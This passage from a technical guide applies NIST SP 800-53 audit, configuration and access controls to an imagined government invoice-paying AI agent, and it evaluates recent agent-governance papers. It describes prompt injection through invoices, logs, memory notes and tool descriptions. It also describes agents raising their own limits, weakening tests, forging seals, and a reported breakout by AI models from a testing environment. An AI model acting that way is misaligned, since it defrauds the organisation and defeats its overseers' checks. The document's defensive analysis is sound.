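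To do this, Tony needed remote access to every machine and permission to configure the audit logs. In what Maiti calls the audit agent paradox, the agent that protects the others becomes the most valuable target, because an attacker who takes it over can reach them all. The company limited Tony's account to fleet management and recorded its actions in a cloud log that Tony couldn't change or delete. Maiti accepts that these measures block the most direct attacks but don't resolve the paradox. The log would help the company discover what a hijacked Tony had done, but by then the attack might have reached nine machines.

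If a log contains the text that the first agent read, including the attacker's instructions, an agent that reviews the log will read those instructions too. An instruction for any reader to treat the payment as approved could work on both agents.

Maiti proposes three alternatives: scanners that aren't agents, audit trails secured by dedicated hardware, and separate systems for finding faults and fixing them. The company's results support the first. A fixed script can find passwords in a startup file or a file that anyone can read, and an email can't change what it reports. Maiti doesn't compare Tony with such a script, so the case gives little reason to think the company needed an agent for this work.

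The finance office could use ordinary programs for rules it can state exactly, such as flagging a mismatched bank account. If it also wants a model to look for oddities nobody has thought of, it can give the model a read-only copy of the log and a single tool, for raising alerts. A hijacked reviewer could then miss a theft or raise a false alarm, but it couldn't change a payment, a setting or a record. The office would lose Tony's same-day repairs, because a member of staff would have to act on each alert.

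### Proving who acted

AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed certain actions. The organisation decides which actions to cover. The usual method is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

The wording already fits an agent, which is a process acting for someone. But a signature on the payment to the account ending in 0938 would prove only that software holding the agent's key had submitted it. Dana Reyes could truthfully say she never approved that payment. To show that she was responsible for it, the office would also need her signature on an earlier document, such as the one authorising the agent to pay invoices under $5,000.

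The office must keep the key away from the model, because an agent that can read its own key can be tricked into sending it to somebody else. Maiti's company is moving to a design in which a separate program holds each agent's passwords and keys and adds them to the agent's requests. The same program could also sign and log each payment request.

For a moderate-impact agent that makes small payments, the office may reasonably decide that AU-10 isn't worth the effort, since a well-protected log will usually show which agent paid. Adding it is easier to justify when two organisations might disagree about what happened. If a supplier signed its invoices, for example, the office could reject a change of bank details that lacked a valid signature, and later prove to the supplier which instructions the office had received.

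## Configuration controls and what they require of an agent

The audit record of a payment lists version 41 of the agent's instructions. That helps an investigator only if the finance office still has version 41 and knows who changed version 40 and why. The configuration management (CM) family covers records of versions and changes, along with limits on what a system can do and who may alter it. Here are its main controls in the order an organisation would work through them.

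| Control | What it covers | Baselines | Enhancements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-9 | A plan that names the items to track | Moderate and high | None |
| CM-2 | The approved configuration | All three | CM-2(2), (3) and (7) from moderate |
| CM-3 | Approving changes | Moderate and high | CM-3(2) and (4) from moderate, CM-3(1) and (6) at high |
| CM-4 | Analysing the impact of changes | All three | CM-4(2) from moderate, CM-4(1) at high |
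| CM-5 | Who may make changes | All three | CM-5(1) at high |
| CM-6 | Settings | All three | CM-6(1) and (2) at high |
| CM-7 | Limiting functions | All three | CM-7(1), (2) and (5) from moderate |
| CM-8 | Inventory of components | All three | CM-8(1) and (3) from moderate, CM-8(2) and (4) at high |
| CM-14 | Accepting only signed components | None | None |

The other five controls cover policy (CM-1), software licences (CM-10), user-installed software (CM-11), the location of information (CM-12) and a map of how the system handles personal data (CM-13). CM-12, which applies from the moderate baseline up, requires the office to document which components process and store the information it specifies. If the office specifies suppliers' bank details, the list has to include the model vendor's servers.

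### What counts as part of the agent

CM-9 requires an organisation to define its configuration items, the components whose versions and changes it will track. NIST describes these as hardware, software, firmware and documentation. Much of what determines an agent's behaviour does not fit that description well. For example, an agent's memory looks like ordinary data, and a rented model is software that the organisation never has a copy of.

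| Item | Who changes it | Can it change without the office noticing? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor | Yes, especially if the office requests the model by a general name |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The office | Only if staff can edit the live copy |
| Tool descriptions | The office, or the supplier of an outside tool | Yes, for outside tools |
| Tool permissions | The office | Only if it doesn't control who can edit them |
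| Connected servers (outside programs that offer tools) | The office chooses them and their owners update them | Yes |
| Memory | The agent, as it works | Yes |
| Retrieval sources (documents and databases the agent consults) | Whoever edits them | Yes |
| Sampling settings (how much randomness the model uses) | The office, where the vendor allows it | Yes, if the office relies on the vendor's defaults |

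Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. The model reads a short text about each tool to decide when to call it, so a new description can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. If the supplier of a currency converter added a line asking for the full invoice with every request, the agent might start sending it bank details.

The office chooses its own configuration items, so it could arguably meet CM-9 by tracking only its servers and payment software, even though that would leave out nearly everything in this table.

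### A baseline for the invoice agent

CM-2 requires a current baseline configuration, which is a reviewed and agreed description of how the system is set up. In SP 800-53B, "baseline" instead means a set of controls. The organisation must review the description at an interval it chooses, in circumstances it defines, and whenever it installs or upgrades components. The finance office's baseline configuration might look like this:

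| Item | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Agent and account | Domestic invoice agent, signing in as invoice-domestic |
| Responsible person | Dana Reyes, head of accounts payable |
| Model | One dated version, named in full, with no automatic upgrades |
| Instructions | Version 41, with its hash |
| Tools | Open an email or attachment, look up a supplier, fetch an order, submit a payment |
| Tool descriptions | A hash of each |
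| Connected servers | Mail, orders and payments, all inside the agency |
| Payment rules, enforced by the payment system | At most $5,000, against a matching order, to the account on the supplier file |
| Memory | Off |
| Retrieval sources | Supplier file and order database, both read-only |
| Sampling and run limits | Lowest randomness the vendor offers, at most 30 tool calls per invoice |
| Agent software | Version numbers of the program and its libraries |
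| Test results | Errors on 3,000 past invoices and 200 hostile ones, with the date |

The new rule about the supplier file would have blocked the $4,180 payment to the account ending in 0938. The test results, which aren't a setting, record how the approved combination behaved so that staff can compare the next version with it.

CM-2(3), in the moderate baseline, requires the office to keep earlier versions so that it can restore them. It should save all the configuration items together. If staff restored version 40 of the instructions but kept the newer tool descriptions, they would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

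Records like these seem to be uncommon. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 files that configure AI agents. Nobody had changed 58% of these files since adding them. The files were young, with a median age of four months, but people also revised them less often than the automation scripts in the same collection (0.4 against 0.6 changes per month). Fewer than 1% declared what the agent was permitted to do, though Madatha warns that the program used to find these declarations was fragile.

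Madatha emphasizes another result most, that 10.1% of the files are exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. This is weaker evidence about agents than it appears, because four fifths of the files in that count are automation scripts. None of the figures come from inside government agencies, which may keep better records.

### Which changes need approval

CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it, and keep a record. Many organisations give this job to a change board, and CM-3(4), in the moderate baseline, requires the board to include security and privacy staff. Changes to an agent are likely to escape review when the organisation decides which types to control. A board that meets monthly to discuss server upgrades may not want to review a reworded sentence in a prompt, so the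 organisation may class prompt edits as routine and exempt them.

NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI warns in its text for CM-4 that "Minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and may introduce bias, drift or inaccuracy. It extends the impact analysis to the machine learning software, the infrastructure, the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. The warning applies at least as well to agents, because an agent's altered behaviour can include making payments.

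The draft text for CM-2 adds AI components, including software libraries, data pipelines and model configuration files, to the baseline configuration. It doesn't mention prompts, tool descriptions or memory. NIST marks the entry as applying to the training and maintenance of a model but not to its deployment. For an agency that rents a finished model, deployment is when staff write the instructions and connect the tools.

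Neither entry adds a requirement, but the statement in CM-4 already covers "changes to the system" without exempting small ones. The office can act on the warning by listing every edit to the agent's instructions, however short, as a controlled change under CM-3.

NIST is considering adding CM-3, CM-4(1), CM-5 and CM-6 to the overlay. CM-7 isn't on the list, probably because a model that ranks job applicants has no tools to restrict, but an overlay for agents will need it.

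### What an impact analysis can show

CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse changes for security and privacy impacts before making them. NIST expects skilled people to do this by reviewing design documents and working out how a change might affect the controls. This works for ordinary code, but nobody can predict how an agent will handle a given task by reading a reworded prompt or a new model's weights.

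An analyst can still work out what the agent would be able to do. With limits of 2,000 payments a day and $5,000 per payment, its mistakes can cost at most $10 million a day. A new model with the same tools and limits does not change that maximum. A tool for editing the supplier file, however, would let the agent change a supplier's account and pay the new account, defeating the rule that limits payments to accounts on the file. The board can reject that tool without predicting how often the agent would misuse it.

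The office has to run tests to learn how often errors occur, and rare errors take many tests to find. It needs to test about 3,000 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000. Comparing two versions takes more invoices. If a change doubled the error rate from one to two in 1,000, the office would need about 18,500 invoices on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is more than nine days of live work, although several copies of the agent running at once could finish it faster.

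Invoices with planted instructions need a separate test. If the agent resists the instructions in all 200 of them, the true success rate of attacks like those could still be as high as 1.5%. The result also provides little evidence about attacks that the testers didn't think of.

CM-3(2), in the moderate baseline, requires testing before a change is final. CM-4(1), which requires a separate test environment, is only in the high baseline, so the office should add it. After the change, CM-4(2) requires a check that the affected controls still work. The office could combine that check with a gradual release, giving the new version 100 invoices on its first day. It would almost certainly notice an error that affects one invoice in 20, but at that pace it would need about six months to detect a doubling in the rate of the rare error.

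An impact analysis for an agent can establish the worst outcome its permissions allow and estimate how often the agent fails on particular kinds of invoice, but it can't show that a change is harmless. An analyst who reports "no impact found" should also report how many cases the office ran and how large an effect the tests could have missed.

### Limiting tools, settings and access

CM-7 reduces the worst damage an agent can do. It requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only the capabilities its mission needs, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, software and services that the organisation specifies. For the invoice agent, the office could list the four tools in the agent's baseline as the needed capabilities and block the rest.

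CM-7(5) allows only listed programs to run, but an agent that can write code can get around this if the list includes the programming language Python, because it can run any script it writes through an approved program. NIST notes in its discussion of the control that organisations can monitor software at the level of individual scripts. An office that doesn't need its agent to write code should leave Python off the list.

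The agent's settings under CM-6 include its randomness and its cap on tool calls. Lowering the randomness makes the agent's results easier to compare but not identical, and some vendors don't let customers adjust it. The cap is more dependable because the office's own software enforces it.

CM-5 restricts who can make changes. An office that restricts access to its payment code may still let anyone in accounts edit an agent's prompt, because the prompt is written in English and the accounts staff know the invoices best. They should be able to suggest wording, but only the release process should be able to replace the live prompt.

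CM-14 can enforce that separation. It blocks the installation of chosen components unless they carry a digital signature the organisation recognises. The office could apply it to the agent's software and, if "software" is read broadly, to its instructions and tool descriptions. It can't apply CM-14 to a rented model, because the office doesn't install the model and knows it only by the version identifier the vendor returns with each reply.

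### Inventories and bills of materials

CM-8 requires an inventory that accurately reflects the system and includes all its components. For software, this inventory is often a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages a program contains. Similar lists for AI, called AI-BOMs and ML-BOMs, record details of models and their training. An assessor could not learn from any of these lists that the invoice agent can submit payments.

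*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format for this missing information. It covers an agent's tools, permissions, autonomy, memory, credentials, approval rules and logs, and refers to an ordinary SBOM for the packages. It stores hashes of prompts, so a supplier can share the file without revealing the prompts themselves.

They filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agent Aider, AutoGPT and PrivateGPT, and compiled 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. A fixed formula then gave each agent a risk score out of 100, based on these six inputs:

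- how much the agent does without a person
- the most dangerous tool it has
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to the outside world
- how long its memory lasts
- weaknesses in governance, such as missing approvals or logs

The mean score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest at 71.0. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the two formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", only 46% of the time. A security team could use the scores to decide which agent to review first, but the labels are too inconsistent to justify a rule that bans every agent labelled "high".

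A separate auditability score measures whether investigators could reconstruct an incident. It combines logging, protection against tampering, retention, control of prompt changes, hashes of tool descriptions and records of origin. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. These are small groups of open-source products, and an organisation can add its own logging around any of them. Still, judging by these scores, an agency shouldn't expect an agent to produce the records that the AU family requires by default.

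Dutta and Moharir also compared their format with the older ones on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for SBOMs, 1.5 for AI-BOMs and 2 for ML-BOMs. They chose the 16 capabilities themselves, and the older formats scored zero on 13 of them, so the comparison mostly reflects what they designed the new format to include.

Their test of changes is more useful. They altered 33 entries, for example by adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log, and their program identified all 33 by comparing two versions of a file with fixed fields. This is easy for software once somebody has recorded the change. If a developer connects a new tool and doesn't update the file, the program can't detect the change. An office that adopts the format should generate the file from the live system, so that the program also detects changes nobody recorded.

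### Madatha's change gates

Madatha's control plane applies similar ideas to coding agents and adds gates that can stop a change. It treats an agent's configuration files as software packages. Each agent has a manifest that records its supplier, name, version, dependencies, hash, unique identifier and date. These fields follow the US government's minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM). The version is a hash of the agent's definition, so even a one-letter edit produces a new version.

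When someone installs an agent, the program recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match the registry or if the program finds something that looks like a password. Another check compares permissions against five tiers, so an agent in the read-only tier that declares a command-line tool will fail to install. Other parts of the system block commands associated with past attacks, require human approval at four points in a project, and hand a problem to a person after three failed attempts to fix it.

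All these gates are ordinary code. Madatha argues that an unpredictable component can't be trusted to control another. That is a good reason to keep a model out of the final decision on permissions, which a program can check exactly. It is harder for a program to check exactly how a prompt affects behaviour, as Madatha's own measure of prompt changes shows.

That measure, called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two versions share by the number that appear in either. The program treats a score of 0.8 or more as low risk. Adding one new word to a prompt with 100 distinct words gives 100/101, or about 0.99. Suppose the finance office's prompt contains the line "do not pay invoices without an order number" and someone deletes "not". If "not" appears anywhere else in the prompt, both versions contain the same set of words and the score is 1. The hash would show that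 someone had edited the prompt, but the office would have to test the agent on invoices to find out that it had started paying those without order numbers.

Madatha tested the gates using 237 agent definitions and added deliberate violations. The gates caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden commands or paths. Madatha stresses that these results show only that each detector catches the inputs it was written to catch. They don't measure whether teams using the system have fewer incidents or how much the gates slow them down.

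The gates also check what an agent's file declares, but the program that runs the agent may not enforce those declarations. Madatha reports that four of the seven coding tools the system supports, including Codex and Windsurf, have little or no such enforcement. For CM-7, an assessor should therefore ask the agent to use a forbidden tool and check whether the program blocks it.

### When the vendor replaces the model

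ChatGPT Enterprise received its FedRAMP Moderate authorisation in April 2026, when OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 among the models available to agencies. The authorisation applies to the service, so a new model inside it doesn't need its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and it reached federal customers the next day under the existing authorisation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, published in August.

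The new model can still bring new risks. Nextgov/FCW also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was among several that carried out an automated attack on the AI company Hugging Face after a breach from a testing environment. An agency whose agent has command-line access would have good reason to analyse the change of model before making it.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out how much warning an agency gets.

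| Type of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements to code | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the provider finishes |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that handles federal data differently, such as by training on it | At least 30 business days before the provider starts, with final plans at least 10 business days before |
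| Certification class | Moving to a different class | Requires a new assessment |

A provider may therefore add a model and tell its customers two weeks later. By then, the invoice agent could have used it to process 28,000 invoices. The provider might also class a small revision of an existing model as a normal improvement and tell nobody. Providers could adopt these rules from July 2026, and services already certified under FedRAMP's 20x path must follow them from January 2027. Under an earlier version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, providers could likewise make most changes without advance approval, and agency officials were expected to account for the risk.

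This arrangement is defensible, because if every new model needed government approval, agencies would run older ones for months, including models that are easier to trick. The provider must also include its impact analysis with the notice, and in October FedRAMP linked CM-4 to the duty to evaluate changes. But the finance office still has to test the new model with its own instructions and tools, preferably before the model makes any payments.

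An agency can test a new model before switching to it only if it controls when it switches. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies can use the latest model family and snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model, but not legacy models. An agency can therefore name a snapshot in its baseline and upgrade when its tests are done, but only until OpenAI retires that snapshot. After that, the agency can't restore an agent that ran on the snapshot, even if it kept every earlier prompt and setting, as CM-2(3) requires.

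OpenAI is stricter about changes on the customer's side. Agencies that use its command-line coding tool must install only version 0.143.0-alpha.38 and leave the supplied configuration file unmodified. Some changes on OpenAI's side are also optional or limited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* says that GPT-5.5 Instant stays off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enables it. When OpenAI stopped some Enterprise customers from creating custom versions of ChatGPT in October, it exempted FedRAMP workspaces, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). A vendor can evidently give government customers a different schedule, so agencies should ask for advance notice and a period when both the old and new models are available.

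The office can also use CM-3(5), an enhancement outside all the control baselines that requires an automatic response to unauthorised changes. Its software could compare the model identifier in every reply with the one in the office's baseline configuration and stop payments if they differ. To catch a change that does not alter the identifier, the office could run the same 200 invoices every night and check whether any decisions have changed. That would reveal a large change in behaviour but probably miss a small one.

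### When memory changes the agent

The baseline for the invoice agent has memory switched off. Suppose the office turns it on so that the agent can remember which suppliers always leave out the order number. This is a controlled change that staff can test and approve, but the notes the agent then writes are not treated as controlled changes unless the office decides they should be.

Suppose a dishonest supplier emails an agent that pays invoices, claiming that its repeat invoices are for separate deliveries. The agent saves a note of this. Two months later, it receives the same bill twice, reads the note and pays both. The model, instructions and tools all still match the baseline, and nobody has submitted a change request. An assessor who compared every setting with its approved value would find nothing wrong, because the baseline doesn't cover the agent's saved notes.

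Treating each note as a configuration change would be safe but slow. If one invoice in 20 produced a note, the change board would receive 100 requests a day. If the office controls none of the notes, anyone with the office's email address can alter how the agent behaves. A workable compromise is to control the rules for memory and restrict what the notes can affect. The office could let notes expire after 30 days, require staff to approve any note about payments, and save a daily copy of the memory so that it can restore an earlier version. It should also log which notes the agent read before each payment.

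The AgentRiskBOM format records what kind of memory an agent has, how long it keeps information and whether anyone logs what it writes, so the comparison program would detect someone turning memory on. The format doesn't record the notes themselves, so the program would miss the one from March.

Retrieval sources raise the same problem more slowly. If a clerk rewrites a policy document that the agent consults, the agent may act differently the same day. But people usually write those documents, and most offices already have a way to approve and date them.

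### When the agent makes the changes

NIST's discussion of CM-5 says that organisations permit only "qualified and authorized individuals" to initiate changes, but the control statement doesn't mention individuals. It requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce access restrictions for system changes, so the organisation could authorise an agent's account to edit live systems and still meet CM-5.

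The finance office should at least prevent the invoice agent from changing itself. If the agent can edit the file that contains its payment limit, it can raise the limit. The limit should be in the payment system, under a different account, and the agent should have read-only access to its own instructions and list of tools. CM-5(4), which is in no baseline, requires two approvals for changes that the organization selects. NIST describes the approvers as two qualified individuals who are accountable for the change, but only in the control's discussion. The office should therefore state in its own version of the control that a second agent doesn't count as an approver.

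An agent that changes other systems, such as a coding agent that maintains the office's payment software, is harder to restrict because making changes is its job. In Madatha's system, agents in one tier can write only to folders listed in their definitions, and the program rejects paths that lead outside those folders. The tier for general coding agents doesn't have this restriction.

Madatha's system also instructs the coding agent to report which files it changed for each requirement. Madatha accepts that this relies on the agent's cooperation, which a misdirected agent might not give. A later comparison with the code's history will flag unreported files, but only after the agent has edited them. The seal on the list of installed configurations has a similar weakness. By default, its key comes from the file's location, so any program running under the same user account, including a coding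 agent with a command line, can forge a valid seal. As with its audit logs, the office should keep the signing key where the agent can't access it.

Human review is still the main safeguard, but it takes time. If the coding agent proposes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the office needs ten hours of review a day. It could reserve human review for changes to payment rules, permissions and logging, and let automated tests approve the rest. The coding agent must then be unable to edit those tests, or it could get a faulty change approved by weakening the test that would have caught the fault.

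## Access and identity controls when an agent acts for someone

A rule that stops the coding agent from editing its own tests works only if the system can tell the agent from the developer who started it. If the agent signs in with the developer's password, it can make every change that CM-5 restrictions allow the developer to make, and the audit log records those changes under the developer's name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), a design paper from the vendor Aurite AI, points out that no later log can distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

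The finance office might adapt the main controls in the Access Control (AC) and Identification and Authentication (IA) families to its invoice agent like this:

| Control | Baselines | What the office might require |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, accounts | All three | Each agent has its own account, a named manager and an end date |
| AC-3, enforcing permissions | All three | The payment system checks the amount, order and bank account of every payment |
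| AC-5, separation of duties | Moderate and high | No agent can both edit a supplier's details and pay that supplier |
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate and high | Each run can pay only the invoice it is working on |
| IA-2, identifying users | All three | Every agent account has a record of the person it acts for |
| IA-9, identifying services | None | Agents and the servers they call prove their identities to each other |

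### "Processes acting on behalf of users"

AC-6 applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". IA-2 requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to the processes acting for them. An agent is such a process, so the catalogue already covers it, and an assessor can already ask whom each agent acts for.

The phrase best fits a process like a backup job, which a user starts and which does what the command specifies. Each run of the invoice agent is started by an arriving email rather than by a person. Dana Reyes, the head of accounts payable, is responsible for the agent but has never seen most of the invoices it pays.

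When nobody knows what steps an agent will take, it is also hard to determine what access its task requires. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege in that situation and leave the question open.

The biggest gap is in determining whose instructions an agent is following. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice, security engineers call it a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority. AC-6 (least privilege) limits what the agent can do, but does not require a check on who is directing it.

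### Whose account the agent uses

AC-2 requires an organisation to define which types of account it allows and prohibits, approve new accounts, assign people to manage them, and review them at an interval it chooses. It doesn't forbid an agent to work under a person's account, so the organisation should add this to its list of prohibited account types. Fisher says that people often give agents personal or company passwords as a shortcut, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to whoever operates it.

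A separate account can give an agent more rights than the person using it has. Suppose a clerk who may see only domestic suppliers' files asks the agent for a foreign supplier's bank details. If the agent's account can open that supplier's file, the clerk can get them. AC-6(8), which is not in any baseline, prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the user who runs it. The office could apply it to requests from staff, so that the agent uses only rights that it and the clerk both have.

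AC-2(3), in the moderate baseline, requires organizations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, or have been idle for a set time. If Dana leaves, the agent's account should stop working until somebody else takes responsibility for it. A 90-day idle limit suits an employee but is far too long for an agent copy that runs for two minutes. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform inspects the running program and issues it a credential that lasts minutes.

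An AC-2 review covers only the accounts the office knows about, so it can miss agents, which anyone who can call a model can create. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing the agents that appear in code, the programs actually running, and the credentials in use. A credential that matches no known code is the most worrying result.

Under IA-9, an organisation must uniquely identify the services it chooses to cover before they communicate. Many agents use an API key or a bearer token, which is a string that works for whoever presents it. If the domestic and foreign invoice agents share one key, the office fails to identify each agent uniquely, as IA-9 requires. Fisher recommends short-lived tokens with narrow rights, and mentions a method that ties a token to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief would need both the token and the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting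 tokens.

### Rights for the role or for the task

Because its rights are fixed for its role, the invoice agent can pay any matching invoice of up to $5,000 at any time. The office caps each run at 30 tool calls, so a hijacked run could submit nearly 30 payments, worth almost $150,000. The payment system pays only accounts on the supplier file, but a dishonest supplier with many open orders could still collect payment for goods it never delivered.

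With rights fixed for the task, the same run could make only one payment of at most $4,180 to supplier 2207, against order 3316, within ten minutes. An ordinary program should set those values from the purchase order. If the agent set them after reading the invoice, the attacker could influence the limit as well as the payment.

AC-3 requires a system to enforce approved permissions but lets the organisation decide how detailed they are. A policy with only the rule "the agent may use the payment system" would satisfy it. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that for agents the important limits are usually on a call's parameters, such as the recipient and the amount. Existing standards can express some of these limits. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service. Fisher notes that one of its extensions, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions.

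Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for access controls. Approving 2,000 payments a day at ten seconds each would take Dana more than five and a half hours. Fisher warns that people who receive constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, as some victims do when attackers flood their phones with login prompts. The office should save approvals for unusual cases, such as a change of bank details.

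### Two agents running the same model

AC-5 requires an organisation to document which "duties of individuals" it must separate and to set access rights accordingly. The finance office might use one agent to check invoices and another to pay them, but AC-5 refers to individuals, and both agents act for Dana. If one developer can edit both agents' instructions, one person still controls the whole process.

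Two agents that use the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a hidden instruction fools the model 5% of the time. If the agents failed independently, the instruction would fool both about once in 400 attempts. If whatever fools the first always fools the second, the instruction would fool both about once in 20, and the second agent would add no protection. Using another vendor's model may help, but different models can share a weakness.

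What the second agent reads matters more. If it reads the whole invoice, the attacker can address both agents. If it reads only the supplier number, order number, amount and account, the attacker has little room for an instruction, and even the same model could usefully compare those fields with the order, though an ordinary program could do so more reliably.

An assessor should require more than the presence of two agents as proof of separation of duties. Better evidence would be that neither agent's account can do the other's job, that different people control their instructions, and that the checking agent doesn't depend on text an outsider wrote. For payments large enough to need AC-3(2), the office should still require two people.

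### A chain of delegation

When agents split up work, one has to give another permission to act. The steps below adapt a design for federal agencies that Patil proposed in *SentinelAgent* (April 2026). An ordinary program, here called the permission service, issues every grant.

1. Dana grants the paying agent its rights for the day. The service checks her identity and confirms that she holds those rights and may pass them on. It then issues a signed token that lists the rights and an expiry time.
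2. When an invoice arrives, the paying agent requests a token that lets the reading agent open that email and its attachment for ten minutes. The service checks that it knows both agents, that Dana's grant is still valid, and that the paying agent holds every right it wants to pass on. The new token must not outlast the first.
3. The service signs the second token and includes a hash of the first, so an investigator can follow the chain back to Dana.
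4. The reading agent presents its token to the mail server. The server checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the token belongs to the agent presenting it, and whether it covers this email.
5. The reading agent returns the supplier, order number and amount. The software around the paying agent rejects anything else.

The order of the agents matters because rights can only narrow as they pass down the chain. If the reading agent came first, it would need payment rights to pass them on, even though strangers can email it. In the order above, the paying agent must hold the right to open email, but the office can leave the email tool off that agent's list.

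To revoke a grant, the service cancels its token and every token derived from it. Cancelling Dana's grant therefore stops both agents, while cancelling the reading agent's token leaves the paying agent running. How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how often other systems check for cancelled tokens. If the payment system checks every five minutes, the agent could submit about 21 more payments, worth up to $105,000, between checks at the normal rate for an eight-hour day. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks before every action, so a revocation takes effect at the next one.

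AC-3(8) covers the timing of access revocation. No baseline includes it, and each organisation sets its own timing rule, so the office should add the control and require a check before each payment. Revocation can't recall money already sent or remove false information that the reading agent has already passed on, so the office should discard any unfinished payment that relied on that information.

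### Limiting prompt injection

Booth and colleagues ask separately how to prevent prompt injection and how to reduce its effects. Least privilege helps only to reduce the effects. A hidden instruction still reaches the model and may change what it tries to do, but the permission check blocks any attempt that exceeds the agent's permissions.

Limiting an agent's rights doesn't prevent harmful actions that those rights allow. An agent that reads invoices but can't pay anyone might still be tricked into reporting a $4,180 invoice as $4,900. If the purchase order covers the higher amount, the payment goes through. Tighter rights leave fewer harmful actions available, but removing all of them would usually make the agent useless.

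### What SentinelAgent enforces

Patil's permission service enforces seven properties.

| Property | What it means | Example for the finance office |
|---|---|---|
| P1, narrowing | An agent can pass on only rights it has | The reading agent can't receive rights the paying agent lacks |
| P2, intent | Each subtask must fit the original request | "Read this invoice" fits, "export all suppliers" doesn't |
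| P3, policy | Rules attached to the first grant apply to all later ones | A logging rule for the first agent also covers the second |
| P4, reconstruction | Each token links to the one before | An investigator can trace a call back to Dana |
| P5, containment | Revocation limits further unauthorised actions | The payment system checks for revocation before each payment |
| P6, actions | Only listed calls to other systems go through | The reading agent can't call the payment system |
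| P7, outputs | Only listed kinds of output go through | The reading agent can return invoice fields but not a profile of the supplier |

Six of these are exact rules that a program can check. P2 is probabilistic because it concerns meaning. The service first searches a subtask for suspicious words, then uses a small language model to check whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. Patil gives examples that no reader could classify from the text alone. For example, "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility" could describe a legitimate review or an attempt to deny people benefits unfairly.

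Patil tested the system on 516 written scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate requests. It stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate request. P6 alone stopped 130 attacks and P7 stopped the other 20, so the intent check made no difference to the total. Two further sets of attacks, 75 in all, also failed.

These are good results for attacks that break a written rule. The payment to the account ending in 0938 wouldn't have broken one. P6 checks the type and address of a call but not its contents, and the agent is allowed to submit payments. A payment receipt is also an expected output, and Patil acknowledges that P7 can't catch manipulation within a permitted type of output. The tests also used labels in place of real outputs, so they skipped the harder task of classifying an output. For the finance office, most of the protection would still come from the rule that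 payments go only to accounts on the supplier file.

The intent check (P2) is much weaker on its own. Training its small model on 190 examples of government tasks raised the share of malicious subtasks it caught from 1.7% to 88.3%, but when Patil reworded the attacks to disguise them, P2 caught 13%. One cause may be a rule that cancels the model's alarm if the subtask contains an ordinary work word, such as "verify", and no suspicious ones. This rule prevents false alarms, but an attacker could exploit it by writing "verify the new account and pay it". P6 and P7 did stop the reworded attacks in Patil's tests.

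Patil also had a program explore 2.7 million states of a formal model of the system, and it found no violation of the six exact properties. This is evidence that the design is consistent, though the guarantees still depend on writing the service correctly. Patil then lists all 126 ways to defeat some but not all of the properties and finds that at least one property always remains. This result is less informative because it is true by definition.

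The P6 and P7 checks each take about half a millisecond, so applying both to 24,000 tool calls a day would add about 22 seconds. The larger drawback is dependence on one service. If that service fails, the agents either stop or run unchecked. The office should stop the payments, as it should when logging fails.

### Twenty controls and no CM

Patil also matches 20 SP 800-53 controls from nine families to the seven properties. Six are from AC, four from AU, three from IA and two from SC, with one each from CA, IR, PM, SA and SI. The mapping helps identify which existing controls a permission service could support, but an assessor should check each entry against the catalogue. The AC-5 entry requires only that high-risk operations involve at least two agents. Patil also labels PM-25 "Insider Threat", but the insider threat control is PM-12, and PM-25 is about limiting personal data in testing,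 training and research.

The four AU controls are AU-2, AU-3, AU-6 and AU-12. AU-10, which covers proving who acted, is not among them, although the tokens look like suitable evidence. Patil's prototype signs the tokens with a shared key, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one. That is tolerable while a single service does all the checking, but a token would be weak evidence in a dispute between two agencies.

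The mapping contains no configuration management (CM) control, although Patil says it includes every control that touches an operation in the chain, such as calling a tool. CM-7, which limits a system to the functions it needs, surely qualifies, since P6 does this with its list of permitted calls.

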